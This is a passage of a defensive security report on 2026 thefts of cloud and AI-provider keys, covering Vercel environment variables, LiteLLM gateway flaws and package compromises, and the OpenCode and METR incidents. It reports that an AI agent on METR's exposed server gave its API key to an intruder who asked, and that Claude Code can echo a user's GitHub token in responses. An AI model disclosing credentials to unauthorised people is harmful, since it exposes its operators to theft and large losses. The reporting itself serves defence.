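Both classes were equally encrypted, so which customers lost secrets depended on the default setting. Vercel's *Sensitive Environment Variables*, a help page last updated in September 2024, tells customers to tick a box when they create a sensitive variable. An engineer who pasted in an API key and clicked "Save" without ticking the box got the readable class. A team's owner who knew about the setting could make the stricter class compulsory for new production and preview variables (preview is for trying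 out a new version of a site).

The stricter class was also inconvenient because customers could not edit a sensitive value. To replace a key, they had to delete the variable and create it again. The class was not available for development variables, which engineers use while writing and testing code. If a customer marked a variable used in both production and development as sensitive, Vercel split it in two and kept an ordinary variable with the same name for development. If that ordinary variable still contained the same API key, anyone who could read the development settings could get the key to the live service. A customer who saw the "Sensitive" label on the production variable might reasonably think the key was safe.

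### What Vercel changed afterwards

Vercel began releasing improvements the day after its first notice. NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0* reproduces the notes for a version of Vercel's command-line program that made production and preview variables sensitive by default. Customers could still make these variables readable, but had to choose that option explicitly. Development variables stayed readable.

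Vercel later replaced the "Sensitive" switch with a choice between two types, described in its *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types*. "Config" values remain readable and are meant for ordinary settings, while "Secret" values are write-only. The new names are clearer, since an engineer saving a password can tell which type to pick without reading a help page. Variables that customers had already marked as sensitive became Secrets automatically.

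According to Vercel's current help page, *Config and Secret environment variables*, customers can use Secrets in development and replace a Secret's value without deleting the variable. Owners can also require each Secret to have a different value in production than elsewhere, so that someone who steals the development key can't use it on the live service.

The new arrangement is weaker in one respect. Vercel has deprecated the policy that let owners force all new production and preview variables into the write-only class, because it also covered harmless settings that people needed to read. Now an engineer who files an API key under Config leaves it readable, and the owner can no longer use the policy to prevent this. A company that wants the old guarantee has to check its variables itself, which Vercel's new overview of a team's variables should make easier.

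Since July 2026, Vercel has also masked sensitive values of at least 32 characters in build logs, where a program might print them by mistake (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). This covers many API keys but not a 16-character database password. The masking applies only to the log, so a malicious program in the build could still read the secrets it receives.

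### Secrets on running servers: the React2Keys campaign

Write-only storage does not protect a secret from an intruder inside the customer's own program, where the value is in plain text. *React2Keys*, published by the security company CloudSEK on 30 November 2026, describes an intruder who collected secrets this way, including environment variables, API keys and database credentials, from exposed servers belonging to more than 400 organisations. CloudSEK counted over 50,000 stolen credentials from more than 19,000 victims.

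The intruder exploited React2Shell, a flaw in React, the programming library that Next.js is built on. The flaw let outsiders run their own code on a vulnerable server without logging in. According to Clubic's *En dix jours, un pirate dérobe plus de 50 000 identifiants* (2026), fixes had been available since December 2025, almost a year before the campaign. Mint's *Hackers steal over 50,000 AI, cloud, access keys in 10 days* (2026) reports that the intruder checked public records of new website certificates every three minutes and could find a newly launched site within minutes. Patching a new site the day after launch might therefore have been too late.

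The count of servers is uncertain because it comes from the thief's own list, as Mint notes, although CloudSEK also recovered a log of stolen data with 1.9 million lines. According to The Geek's *Хакеры взломали 19 тысяч серверов и украли ключи доступа* (2026), the thief's programs searched configuration files as well as environment variables, so not all 50,000 credentials were in environment variables. The campaign is good evidence that secrets on a running server are exposed when someone takes it over, but it can't show whether environment variables are safer than configuration files.

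Attackers had exploited the same flaw in earlier thefts. Talos' *UAT-10608* describes a campaign that compromised at least 766 servers and collected environment secrets and cloud tokens. In another operation, researchers found that a thief's storage contained more than 30,000 distinct names of .env files, the text files from which many programs load environment variables. Keys for AI providers were the largest category of stolen credentials there, according to iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* (2026).

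Installing the fix for React2Shell stops intruders from using that flaw again but does not invalidate the secrets they have already stolen. In the React2Keys campaign, the intruder also added their own login key to some servers and could return after an update. Clubic recommends replacing every secret that a compromised server could reach and removing any unauthorised remote access. If a company gives all its programs the same set of variables, it may have to replace nearly all its credentials. Giving each program only the variables it uses reduces the number of secrets that an intruder can steal and the company has to replace.

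A platform can also keep the secret out of the program. Cloudflare's *Environment variables*, a guide to a service for running code in isolation, tells customers not to put live API keys or other long-lived credentials in the isolated area. A separate program outside it holds the credentials and handles outgoing requests to the services that need them. An intruder who takes over the isolated program can still send requests through the other one and run up charges, up to any spending limit on the key, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. Cloudflare's platform still holds the key, so customers have to trust Cloudflare to keep intruders out of its systems, much as Vercel's customers had to trust Vercel.

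## AI providers' keys stolen in 2026: LiteLLM gateways, OpenCode and METR

Cloudflare advises keeping live API keys in a separate program. For AI models, that program can be an AI gateway, a server that holds the real keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers. A company can send all its programs' requests through the gateway, so the programs need only substitute keys, which work nowhere else.

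A gateway limits what a thief gains from one program but stores all the real keys in one place. In April 2026 an attacker used a newly published flaw to try to read the keys in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. In October an intruder reached keys that users had stored with the online service of OpenCode, a coding tool. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lost only one key, but the thief used it for three weeks.

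### How a gateway replaces the real keys

With a gateway, the support chatbot from the earlier example would hold a substitute key, which LiteLLM calls a virtual key, and send it with each question. The gateway would check which models the key allows and how much of its budget is left, then forward the question to the provider with the real key.

Suppose 40 programs use one OpenAI key. Without a gateway, each program holds a copy, so replacing the key means updating all 40. With a gateway, only the gateway holds the key, and each program gets its own virtual key, which staff can cancel without disturbing the other 39 programs. If a stolen virtual key has a budget of $50 a day, the thief can spend up to $50 a day until someone cancels it.

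The gateway has to read the providers' real keys, because the providers accept nothing else, but it only has to recognise the virtual ones. Another gateway, documented in sofatutor's *Encryption at Rest*, therefore encrypts the real keys, which it can decrypt for each request, and hashes the virtual keys, which cannot be reversed. When a program sends its virtual key, the gateway hashes it and looks for the same hash in the database. Even a fast hash is safe here, because the virtual keys are long and random.

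### Where LiteLLM keeps each key

LiteLLM's database has one table for virtual keys and each key's budget, rate limits, permitted models and spending, according to LiteLLM's *What is stored in the DB*. The gateway stores the keys as hashes, and LiteLLM's settings guide refers to a user's "hashed token".

LiteLLM describes its stored data as only "partially" encrypted. LiteLLM's *Rotating Master Key* lists what the gateway encrypts:

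- the settings for each model, which can include a provider's key
- providers' credentials that an administrator has saved separately
- credentials for MCP servers, which give AI models access to outside tools and data
- environment variables saved in the database.

The key that encrypts these values is called the salt key. Unlike an ordinary salt, it must stay secret. The company running the gateway supplies it as a setting on the server, outside the database, and does the same with the master key, which gives administrator access to the gateway.

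The salt key is optional. Without one, the gateway encrypts stored credentials with the master key, according to LiteLLM's *Adding LLM Credentials*. Anyone with the master key can then both run the gateway and decrypt the credentials in its database. Administrators may send the master key over the network whenever they change a setting, so it has more chances to leak than a key that never leaves the server.

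A company should set a separate salt key before it saves any credentials. Adding one later requires care because the gateway decrypts with whichever key its current settings select, and it would no longer be able to read credentials saved under the master key.

### What a thief gets from the database, the keys or an administrator's account

| | Database alone | Database and encryption key | Administrator access |
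|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' keys | Encrypted | Readable | Usable through the gateway |
| Virtual keys | Hashed | Hashed | The thief can create new ones |
| Budgets, permissions and spending | Readable | Readable | Readable and open to change |
| Where the thief can use the models | Nowhere | Anywhere | Through the gateway |
| How the owner cuts off access | Not needed unless the encryption key leaks | Replace the keys at every provider | Replace the master key and cancel every key the thief created |

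A thief with the database and the encryption key can decrypt the provider keys and call the providers directly, bypassing the gateway's budgets and logs. If the thief instead uses administrator access to send requests through the gateway, they leave traces there, and the owner can stop the spending by shutting it down. This is like the difference between copying a key and using it inside an HSM, although a gateway protects keys from copying much less well.

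The database-only column applies only if nobody can guess the encryption key. If the company set no salt key and a person made up the master key, a thief could guess it offline, as with a weak LastPass master password.

A company can also keep the providers' keys out of the database. LiteLLM's *Secret Managers Overview* says the gateway can read them from an outside secret store, such as AWS's store, HashiCorp Vault or CyberArk Conjur. A copied database would then contain no provider keys, although an intruder who controlled the gateway could still request them.

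LiteLLM can also write virtual keys to the outside store, but this option is off by default. That is the better setting for most companies, because the database needs only a hash of each key, and saving the key itself elsewhere creates a readable copy that the gateway doesn't need.

### The database flaw of April 2026

The LiteLLM gateway checks each caller's key against the database. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 put the caller's text directly into the database query, so a caller could send text that changed the query. The gateway ran the query before deciding whether to let the caller in, so an outsider with no account could do this over a network connection. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an entry in a public register of software flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

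LiteLLM (2026) learned of the flaw through its bug bounty programme and fixed it in version 1.83.7. Clark (2026), head of threat research at the security company Sysdig, writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that the first attack Sysdig observed came 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global advisory database. LiteLLM had posted the advisory on its own project page almost four days before it reached that database. Companies that watched the project page therefore had more than five days to update before the observed attack, compared with a day and a half for those that relied on automatic alerts.

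The attacker went straight to the tables that hold virtual keys, providers' credentials and the gateway's environment variables, and ignored those that describe users and teams. When a query with one spelling of a table's name returned nothing, the attacker switched to the exact internal spelling. Clark infers that the attacker had studied LiteLLM's public source code or had help from a language model.

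Clark saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards, and concludes that the attacker either failed to get a usable key or chose not to use one. The first explanation is plausible because LiteLLM stores virtual keys as hashes, which can't be used as keys, and the attacker would have needed the encryption key to read the other two tables. Clark's warning that a thief could reuse a stolen virtual key from any address therefore seems too pessimistic for a gateway with a strong, separate salt key.

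The flaw was still very serious. SC Media reports that it could also let an attacker change the database. The attacker might then not need to decrypt anything, because they could alter the records that control who may use the gateway and how much they may spend. Clark is therefore right to advise replacing every key on any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet.

Itai Goldman of the security firm Miggo told SC Media that gateways also hold the prompts and answers that pass through them. Replacing keys doesn't undo the theft of this text, which may include customer complaints or unpublished source code.

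In October 2026 LiteLLM announced a private channel that will give member organisations fixes for its most severe flaws before the public gets them. Its reason is that attackers can work out a flaw from its published fix, and AI agents make this faster, which is an understandable concern after the April attack. But everyone outside the channel will unknowingly run a vulnerable gateway for longer, and an attacker who obtains the private fix will have a head start on them.

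### From a valid key to the whole server

Other LiteLLM flaws in 2026 could give an intruder more than the database. On 15 April the security company OX Security described a fault in a software kit that connects AI models to outside tools. The kit ran any command it received. LiteLLM used the kit, and anyone with a valid key could reach this function until LiteLLM restricted it to administrators. The chatbot's virtual key, with its $50 budget, might therefore have been enough to run programs on the server that held every provider's key.

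A separate flaw let outsiders reach some of the gateway's management functions without logging in. LiteLLM says this was possible only in deployments that met three conditions, and it fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0. In principle, an outsider could have combined the two flaws on an older gateway, using the missing login check to get a valid key and then using that key to take over the server. Cyata's researchers similarly combined smaller flaws in their attacks on Vault and Conjur.

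An intruder who controls the gateway can decrypt the providers' keys, as with an unsealed Vault server. Clark recommends that a company let only its own network connect to the gateway. An outsider would then have to break into another of the company's machines first.

### Keys in the logs

A company that hashes and encrypts its keys can still write them to a log by accident. Many LiteLLM customers add guardrails, which screen requests before they reach a model. According to LiteLLM (2026), on 18 March 2026 the company dealt with a fault that appeared when a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request as its result. LiteLLM logged the result, so API keys and other credentials in the request appeared in the logs in plain text.

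The keys went into the gateway's spending records, which some administrators could read, and into the technical data that a gateway sends to a monitoring system, where anyone with access to that system could see them. LiteLLM lists the duration of the fault as unknown.

Callers normally identify themselves to a gateway with virtual keys, so the logs probably contained more virtual keys than providers' keys. A logged request from an administrator that included the master key would have done much more damage. If the company had no salt key, the master key would have been enough to decrypt every credential in the database.

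Logs are a poor place to keep secrets because companies design them to be widely read. Developers search them when a program fails, and an outside monitoring company may keep copies for months. A company that finds a key in its logs can delete the entry, but it also has to replace the key because it rarely knows who has already seen it.

LiteLLM has settings that keep the logs free of information about keys or the text of prompts and answers. Such masking can also cause faults. In August 2026 LiteLLM's developers began passing records of failed requests through a routine that hides credentials. The routine made full copies of data that had previously been shared in memory, so the records roughly doubled in size with each retry. From 7 to 9 September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory and crashed, and a single process reached 61 GB. This happened only because a provider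 kept failing while another part of the customer's system was unreachable.

A more reliable approach is to log only fields listed as harmless. New kinds of data then stay out of the log until someone adds them to the list, and no program has to detect a key in order to hide it.

### Automated searches for AI keys

Thieves can get free use of AI models without breaking into a gateway. Security companies call this kind of theft "LLMjacking", and much of it is automated.

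In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (September 2026) reported that six rented machines took 53 AWS credentials planted on decoy servers over a six-day period. The machines posed as a web crawler called GrokBot and tried the credentials on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, within ten seconds of each theft. They chose the cheapest model, which suggests that the attackers were testing whether the credentials worked, perhaps to sell them.

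Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports a similar experiment, in which its researchers published working AWS keys. Bots checked what each key allowed, listed the AI models it could reach and tried to use those models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz ran decoy AI services, including imitation LiteLLM gateways, for 90 days and recorded attempts to extract credentials from them.

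Decoys show that attackers are looking for exposed keys, but not how often they succeed against real companies. Entro and Wiz also sell protection against such attacks. But the ten-second tests are useful evidence about timing. A developer who publishes a key by mistake should assume that someone has it, even if they remove it five minutes later.

### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode is a program for writing software with the help of AI models. Users who install it on their own computers keep their AI providers' keys there. "Those keys never reach us", its co-founder Dax Raad wrote, as quoted in Spanish by Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026). OpenCode Console, the company's paid online service, instead stores the keys of each team's workspace and uses them on the members' behalf, so that members can share models without seeing the keys, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode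 Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains.

On 16 October 2026 an intruder got into an old OpenCode Console system that the company was about to shut down. The next morning OpenCode emailed the affected users, 1.4% of all Console users, and told them that providers' keys saved in their workspaces might have been exposed. People who used only the local program were not affected.

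Some users had already found out from their bills. One reported charges of $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, another reported more than $700 at OpenAI, and a third estimated a loss of $1,700. These are users' own figures from social media, but the providers' actions support the reports of misuse. Anthropic revoked keys it considered compromised, Google suspended projects showing signs of misuse, and OpenAI returned the credits used in the attack.

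OpenCode has not said how many accounts or keys the 1.4% represents, how the intruder got in or how long they stayed, according to Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés*. It is also unclear whether the old system stored the keys in plain text or could decrypt them on request. The charges suggest the intruder got usable keys either way.

The company linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack", in which someone collects an expensive model's answers to train a cheaper one. According to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, experts cited by TechCrunch questioned this because nobody has shown what the thief used the keys for. The reported charges don't settle the matter, because a thief collecting answers for training might spread requests over many stolen keys, but selling the keys one by one could produce the same pattern.

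Clubic warns that deleting a key from the Console does not disable it at the provider. Deleting a Vercel project likewise left its keys active. The security firm Safeguard advised users to create replacement keys before revoking the old ones, which keeps their programs running. This makes sense for a key that shows no sign of misuse, but if unexplained charges are already appearing, it is better to revoke the key first and accept the interruption.

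Raad said the attackers kept trying to get into OpenCode's systems for 48 hours, and that the AI models his team used to study the malicious code refused to process it. The team made better progress after OpenAI admitted them to a programme that gives verified defenders access to less restrictive models. Companies that plan to use AI to respond to a break-in should arrange such access in advance.

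OpenCode at least told its users the next morning. According to the gateway company Respan's (2026) timeline of its own breach, staff noticed suspicious use of providers' keys at 11 p.m. on 15 June and had replaced the company's internal credentials by 12:31 a.m. Respan told affected users to replace their providers' keys at 2 p.m., 15 hours after noticing the suspicious use. At 3 p.m. it confirmed the cause, a flaw that let customers' code escape from an isolated area. Waiting for more certainty is understandable, but Respan, like Hugging Face, depended on its customers to replace other companies' keys.

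### How METR lost $600,000 in model credits

METR (2026) published an unusually full account of its own loss. In March 2026, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher put them behind a web page meant to require a Google login, and relied on AI to write the program. A flaw in the program silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days.

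METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching public records of newly registered websites for words connected with AI. The intruder in the React2Keys campaign watched similar records. The METR attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They also added their own login to the server to keep their access.

Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not lose that much cash.

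Nobody noticed partly because METR was using free credits, so it received no bill that would have forced it to stop. Keys of this kind also could not be given a spending limit. METR's staff were used to high usage and strange error messages because they run large tests on unreleased models. The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that a provider had rejected for exceeding the rate limit, and seeing those rejections might have revealed that someone else was using the account.

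METR's separation of keys limited the damage. The stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can buy. METR holds other keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards, and the researcher had no access to those keys. If METR had used one key for everything, the thief might have gained access to unreleased models.

Such a separation is harder to maintain than to design. In May, METR accidentally opened a route from a public website to a database of unpublished test results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it also contained some results from sensitive ones. METR found no sign that anyone had read them, although attackers had briefly probed the same route.

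After the theft, METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also tightened its rules on using METR credentials on personal machines, introduced security reviews for public programs and added spending alerts where providers allowed them.

### Spending caps

In February 2026 a thief used the Google key of a company in Mexico to run up a bill of $82,314 in about two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). The company's usual bill was $180 a month. It had no free credits to cover the loss, and by early March Google had not reduced the bill. The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) reports that the company had three people and that the security company Truffle Security had found 2,863 other working Google keys exposed online.

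The table shows how much a daily cap or faster detection would have saved in each case, assuming that each thief spent at a steady rate and would have used the whole cap every day.

| | Actual loss | With a daily cap | Noticed after one day, no cap | Cap and detection after one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, three weeks | $600,000 | $42,000 at $2,000 a day | $28,600 | $2,000 |
| Mexican company, two days | $82,314 | $40 at $20 a day | $41,200 | $20 |

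A cap of $20 a day would have been more than three times the Mexican company's usual spending, so it would rarely have interfered with legitimate work. Choosing a cap is harder for METR, because a cap of $2,000 could stop a large evaluation halfway through, and one high enough to avoid this would let a thief spend much more. METR could raise the cap for planned tests and lower it afterwards, but this would take some administration, and somebody might forget.

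A cap can also reveal a theft. If the thief uses up the daily allowance by noon, the owner's own programs stop working and someone looks into it. But a cap is risky for a service that customers depend on, because a thief can take the service offline by using up the allowance. Key owners should check whether a provider's "limit" stops requests or only sends a warning.

### Separate keys, fixed addresses and alerts

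Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to create a separate key for each project or workspace, restrict what it can do and set a spending limit on it. A reply in the forum thread *OpenAI API token is stolen last Friday* (2026) similarly advised an OpenAI customer to check usage by project and by key and make sure spending limits were in place.

Suppose a company replaces one key capped at $1,000 a day with ten project keys capped at $100 each. A thief who gets one key from a project's server can spend $100 a day instead of $1,000, and the owner can see which project leaked it. But the company has ten keys to replace instead of one, and one project's unused allowance can't be used by another. If all ten keys are in one gateway, a thief who steals them all can again spend $1,000 a day. The limits have to be set at the providers, as Seemant Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock told Global Security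 Mag (2026), because a thief with the real keys doesn't go through the gateway.

If a provider supports it, a customer can also tie a key to certain network addresses, so that requests from anywhere else fail. This suits gateways well, since all their requests come from a few known servers, and a thief who copied the keys from a gateway's database could not use them from another machine. LiteLLM doesn't tie its virtual keys to an address by default, Clark notes, presumably because the programs that use them run in many places. The restriction would be a nuisance for developers who travel, and a company that moved its servers without updating the list would cut off its own service. It might not have helped METR, because the thief had a login on the researcher's server and could have sent requests from there.

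Alerts cause the least trouble for honest users, but they save money only when someone acts on them. At the rate METR lost money, leaving an alert unread from 8 p.m. to 8 a.m. would cost about $14,300. Staff also learn to ignore alerts that go off too often, and METR worked on removing such noise after the theft. A company can have an alert suspend the key automatically if spending rises far above normal. That works for a chatbot with steady traffic, but it would mostly interrupt experiments at a research group whose normal use is erratic.

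## Secrets taken from build systems: the two LiteLLM package compromises of 2026

A company can cap and monitor every key in its gateway and still lose them all if the gateway software it installs contains malware. Users of the LiteLLM gateway faced this risk twice in 2026. In March, intruders uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public site from which most Python users download packages. In October, an intruder made LiteLLM's release system build, sign and publish a third. Both times, the intruders relied on secrets taken from build systems, and their malware collected many more.

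### Why a build machine holds so many secrets

When a developer changes a program's code, a build system (engineers call it CI/CD) starts a temporary machine and runs a list of steps on it, such as these:

1. Download the source code.
2. Install the packages that the code depends on.
3. Run the tests.
4. Scan the result for known flaws.
5. Build the finished package, sign it and publish it.

Most of these steps can need a secret. Downloading private code requires a token, tests may need credentials for a real AI model or database, and publishing requires a signing key and a login for the package site. Nobody is there to type a password, so the build system often supplies the secrets as environment variables, as a hosting platform does.

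If all the steps run on one machine under one user account, the operating system does little to separate them. The scanner in step 4 needs no secrets, but it can read the publishing token meant for step 5, as can every package from step 2 that runs code. A build that installs 200 packages gives the developers of all 200, and anyone who has taken over their accounts, a chance to read its secrets.

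Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, said the group behind the March attack targeted security tools because they run in places likely to contain valuable credentials.

Developers can limit the exposure by running the build steps as separate jobs on separate machines. If a build uses 12 secrets and all its steps run on one machine, an altered scanner gets all 12. It gets none if it runs on its own machine without secrets. The publishing job can then hold only the secrets it needs and run no outside tools.

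### From Trivy to LiteLLM in March

Trivy is a popular open-source program that scans software for known flaws. On 19 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish an altered version of Trivy. BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels of the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub builds. Each label points to a copy of the code, so a developer who asked for an older version by name could still receive an altered one.

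LiteLLM's build installed Trivy automatically. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the altered scanner could read the build machine's environment, and TeamPCP used it to steal LiteLLM's PyPI publishing tokens. In LiteLLM's own *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) write only that they believe the compromise began with Trivy and that a maintainer's PyPI account may have been compromised.

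On 24 March the group uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI. PyPI accepted a package from anyone with a valid token, whether or not it matched the public source code, so the group did not have to change the code on GitHub or run LiteLLM's build.

In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's main server file and ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so any Python program on the machine could set off the malware. The malware searched for environment variables, cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords, and sent what it found to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

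The two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were not affected because its build specifies an exact version of each package. People who installed "litellm" without specifying a version got the newest one, as did some who had never heard of LiteLLM but installed a tool that depends on it. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of the cloud environments in the security company's data.

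An advisory on the security site Openwall (2026) told anyone who had run the malicious versions to replace all credentials available to LiteLLM, because they might have been exposed.

### The 153 GB archive

In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153 GB archive of 433,909 files from the March thefts. Help Net Security reports that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 dumps of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Many of the other files contain passwords and keys but no email address or server name to identify their owner, so some companies can't tell from the archive that they need to replace theirs.

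CloudSEK counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations in what Help Net Security calls a separate dataset. That dataset had about 434,000 files, almost exactly as many as Hudson Rock's. The two firms may well have studied copies of the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence that the count is right.

It is unclear whether the dumps came through LiteLLM or directly through Trivy. Hudson Rock's co-founder, Alon Gal, attributes all of them to the 40 minutes when the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. But the altered Trivy ran on the same kind of build machine and had been circulating for five days by then.

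The download figures also leave it unclear whether the archive came from LiteLLM alone. ITPro gives LiteLLM more than 95 million downloads a month, or about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes, and the archive has about five times that many files. Some of the files may have been stolen through Trivy, or each machine infected through LiteLLM may have sent several. The dates of the dumps could help, since any from before 24 March can't have come from the LiteLLM packages. Meanwhile, companies that ran Trivy that week should check their secrets even if they never installed LiteLLM.

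A domain in the archive means that someone copied credentials belonging to that company. CloudSEK stressed that its figure counts this exposure, not confirmed breaches using those credentials.

Stolen credentials can keep working for months, however. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont contacted one of the affected organisations, which he describes as one of the biggest US technology companies. It told him it had replaced all the credentials. Its rules for outside researchers allowed him to test them, and almost every one still worked about five months after the theft.

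### The key that LiteLLM did not revoke

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The company noticed the mistake at once. The file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to the company's repositories.

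Staff soon overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting alone gave little protection, because an overwritten version on GitHub often stays available to people who know its identifier.

The people working through the list may not have seen the Agent Platform, an experimental tool, as urgent. But it needed access to GitHub to propose changes, and someone had given it a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. A separate account limited to proposing changes in a few repositories would have been enough. Because the platform held the owner's token, anyone with its master key in effect had access to all of the company's code.

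On 10 October, 136 days after the exposure, an intruder used the master key to enter the platform and took the owner's token. The token bypassed two-factor login, as the OAuth tokens did in the Vercel breach. Jensen and Wang add that such tokens also skip the repeat check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes.

LiteLLM's staff could have caught the mistake in May by testing whether the platform still accepted the old key. The company that reassured Beaumont could have run the same test on its own credentials. The test takes a few minutes per key and is more reliable than relying on a ticket marked "done".

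### How the intruder published version 1.107.0

The owner's token gave the intruder control of every repository. The intruder added code to branches (working copies of a project) in several internal repositories. The build system ran that code with access to the secrets configured for each build. The intruder thus obtained tokens for two more engineers' GitHub accounts and for several other internal systems, where the intruder looked mainly for AI providers' keys.

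The intruder next targeted the private repository that controls releases. After failing to get anyone to approve a proposed change, the intruder used the owner's token to switch off the protection and push the change through. From then on, the release process took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", a lookalike of the real "BerriAI/litellm".

Publishing required one person to start the release and another to approve it, but the intruder did both by using two different tokens. A third account then deleted the records of the release jobs, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), which left investigators with less evidence.

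LiteLLM first suspected that the intruder had taken the tokens from a gateway's logs, because it had found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can include a user's GitHub token in a response. Jensen and Wang's report replaced that theory, but the leak still endangers other companies that log complete responses.

The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October, and the Docker images were available from 11:46 to 14:20. LiteLLM's staff learned of the release shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. in California. Removing the images took longer because staff had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

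The Vanguard USA reports that Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads comes from public PyPI statistics. The security company Socket counts about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week, which averages roughly 237,000 over the time the malicious version was available, so the malicious version made up about a fifth of the usual number. Most of the other downloads were presumably for builds that requested a specific older version. The number of victims is probably well below 49,000, since automated builds often download the same package many times a day.

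As in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. Removing the package with the usual tool was therefore risky, because that tool is a Python program. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports the company's advice to delete the files directly. The malware looked for cloud credentials and the login files of AI coding tools. On LiteLLM gateways, it also tried to read the table of providers' keys, which is encrypted, but encryption gives little protection against malware on the same server.

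Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials gave access to. Victims who heard the news when PyPI blocked the package therefore had less than three hours to replace their cloud keys. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

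### Why the changes made after March were not enough

LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* describes the first three days after the March attack, when the company replaced its keys, pinned the tools in its GitHub builds to exact versions and removed about 6,000 old branches that intruders might have misused. The company then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and fewer secrets, and hired an outside firm to audit the gateway. IT-Administrator lists further measures in place by October.

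| Change after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Replaced the publishing, GitHub and Docker keys | The intruder started with a key exposed two months later |
| Removed about 6,000 old branches | The intruder put new code in branches using a valid token |
| Published through a private repository, with no stored PyPI token | The intruder changed the release process in that repository |
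| Signed the Docker images | The release process signed the malicious image |
| Prevented anyone from reassigning a Docker version label | The intruder published a new version |
| Required approval from an account tied to one laptop in the office | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week |

LiteLLM had suspended the laptop rule a few days before the attack so that it could release fixes more often, and any two engineers could then publish together. That rule looks like the one that might have stopped the attack, but Jensen and Wang concede that an intruder with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it without help. They think the intruder used several tokens mainly to attract less attention in the logs.

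The controls were less independent than LiteLLM's first notice suggested when it said that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The owner's token led to the other two engineers' tokens, and the attacker could also use it to switch off the protection on the release repository and the approval rule. The controls made the attack slower and easier to detect, which could have given LiteLLM time to react if an alert had reached someone. But the intruder did not have to compromise a second party, just as Ronin's attacker did not have to compromise one to use the extra validator once Sky Mavis could sign for it.

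### Exchanging an identity token for a publishing token

The March intruders could upload packages from their own machine because LiteLLM's build held a long-lived PyPI token. PyPI offers a way to do without one, called trusted publishing, which about 45,000 projects had adopted by November 2025 according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*. It uses the same principle as the federated logins described earlier. For a project that builds its packages on GitHub, it works like this:

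1. The project's owner tells PyPI once which repository may publish the package, and which workflow (the file that lists the job's steps) has to do it.
2. At each release, the publishing job asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short statement that names the repository and the workflow, says that it is meant for PyPI, and expires within minutes. GitHub signs it with a private key that the job never sees.
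3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature, the expiry time and the intended recipient. It also compares the repository and workflow with the ones that the owner registered.
4. If everything matches, PyPI issues an upload token that works only for that project and expires after 15 minutes.
5. The job uploads the package. The owner has nothing to store or replace afterwards.

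The upload token is like one of Vault's on-demand credentials, except that the job needs no stored password to get it. A thief who reads the build's settings between releases finds no publishing token, and one who copies an upload token during a release has at most 15 minutes to use it.

Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the March attack as it happened. TeamPCP may have stolen LiteLLM's token up to five days before using it, and a 15-minute token would have expired long before then. But if the altered scanner had run inside the publishing job, it could have requested an identity token from GitHub and uploaded a package immediately. Trusted publishing therefore works best when the publishing job runs on a separate machine, only uploads the finished package, and is the only job allowed to request identity tokens for PyPI.

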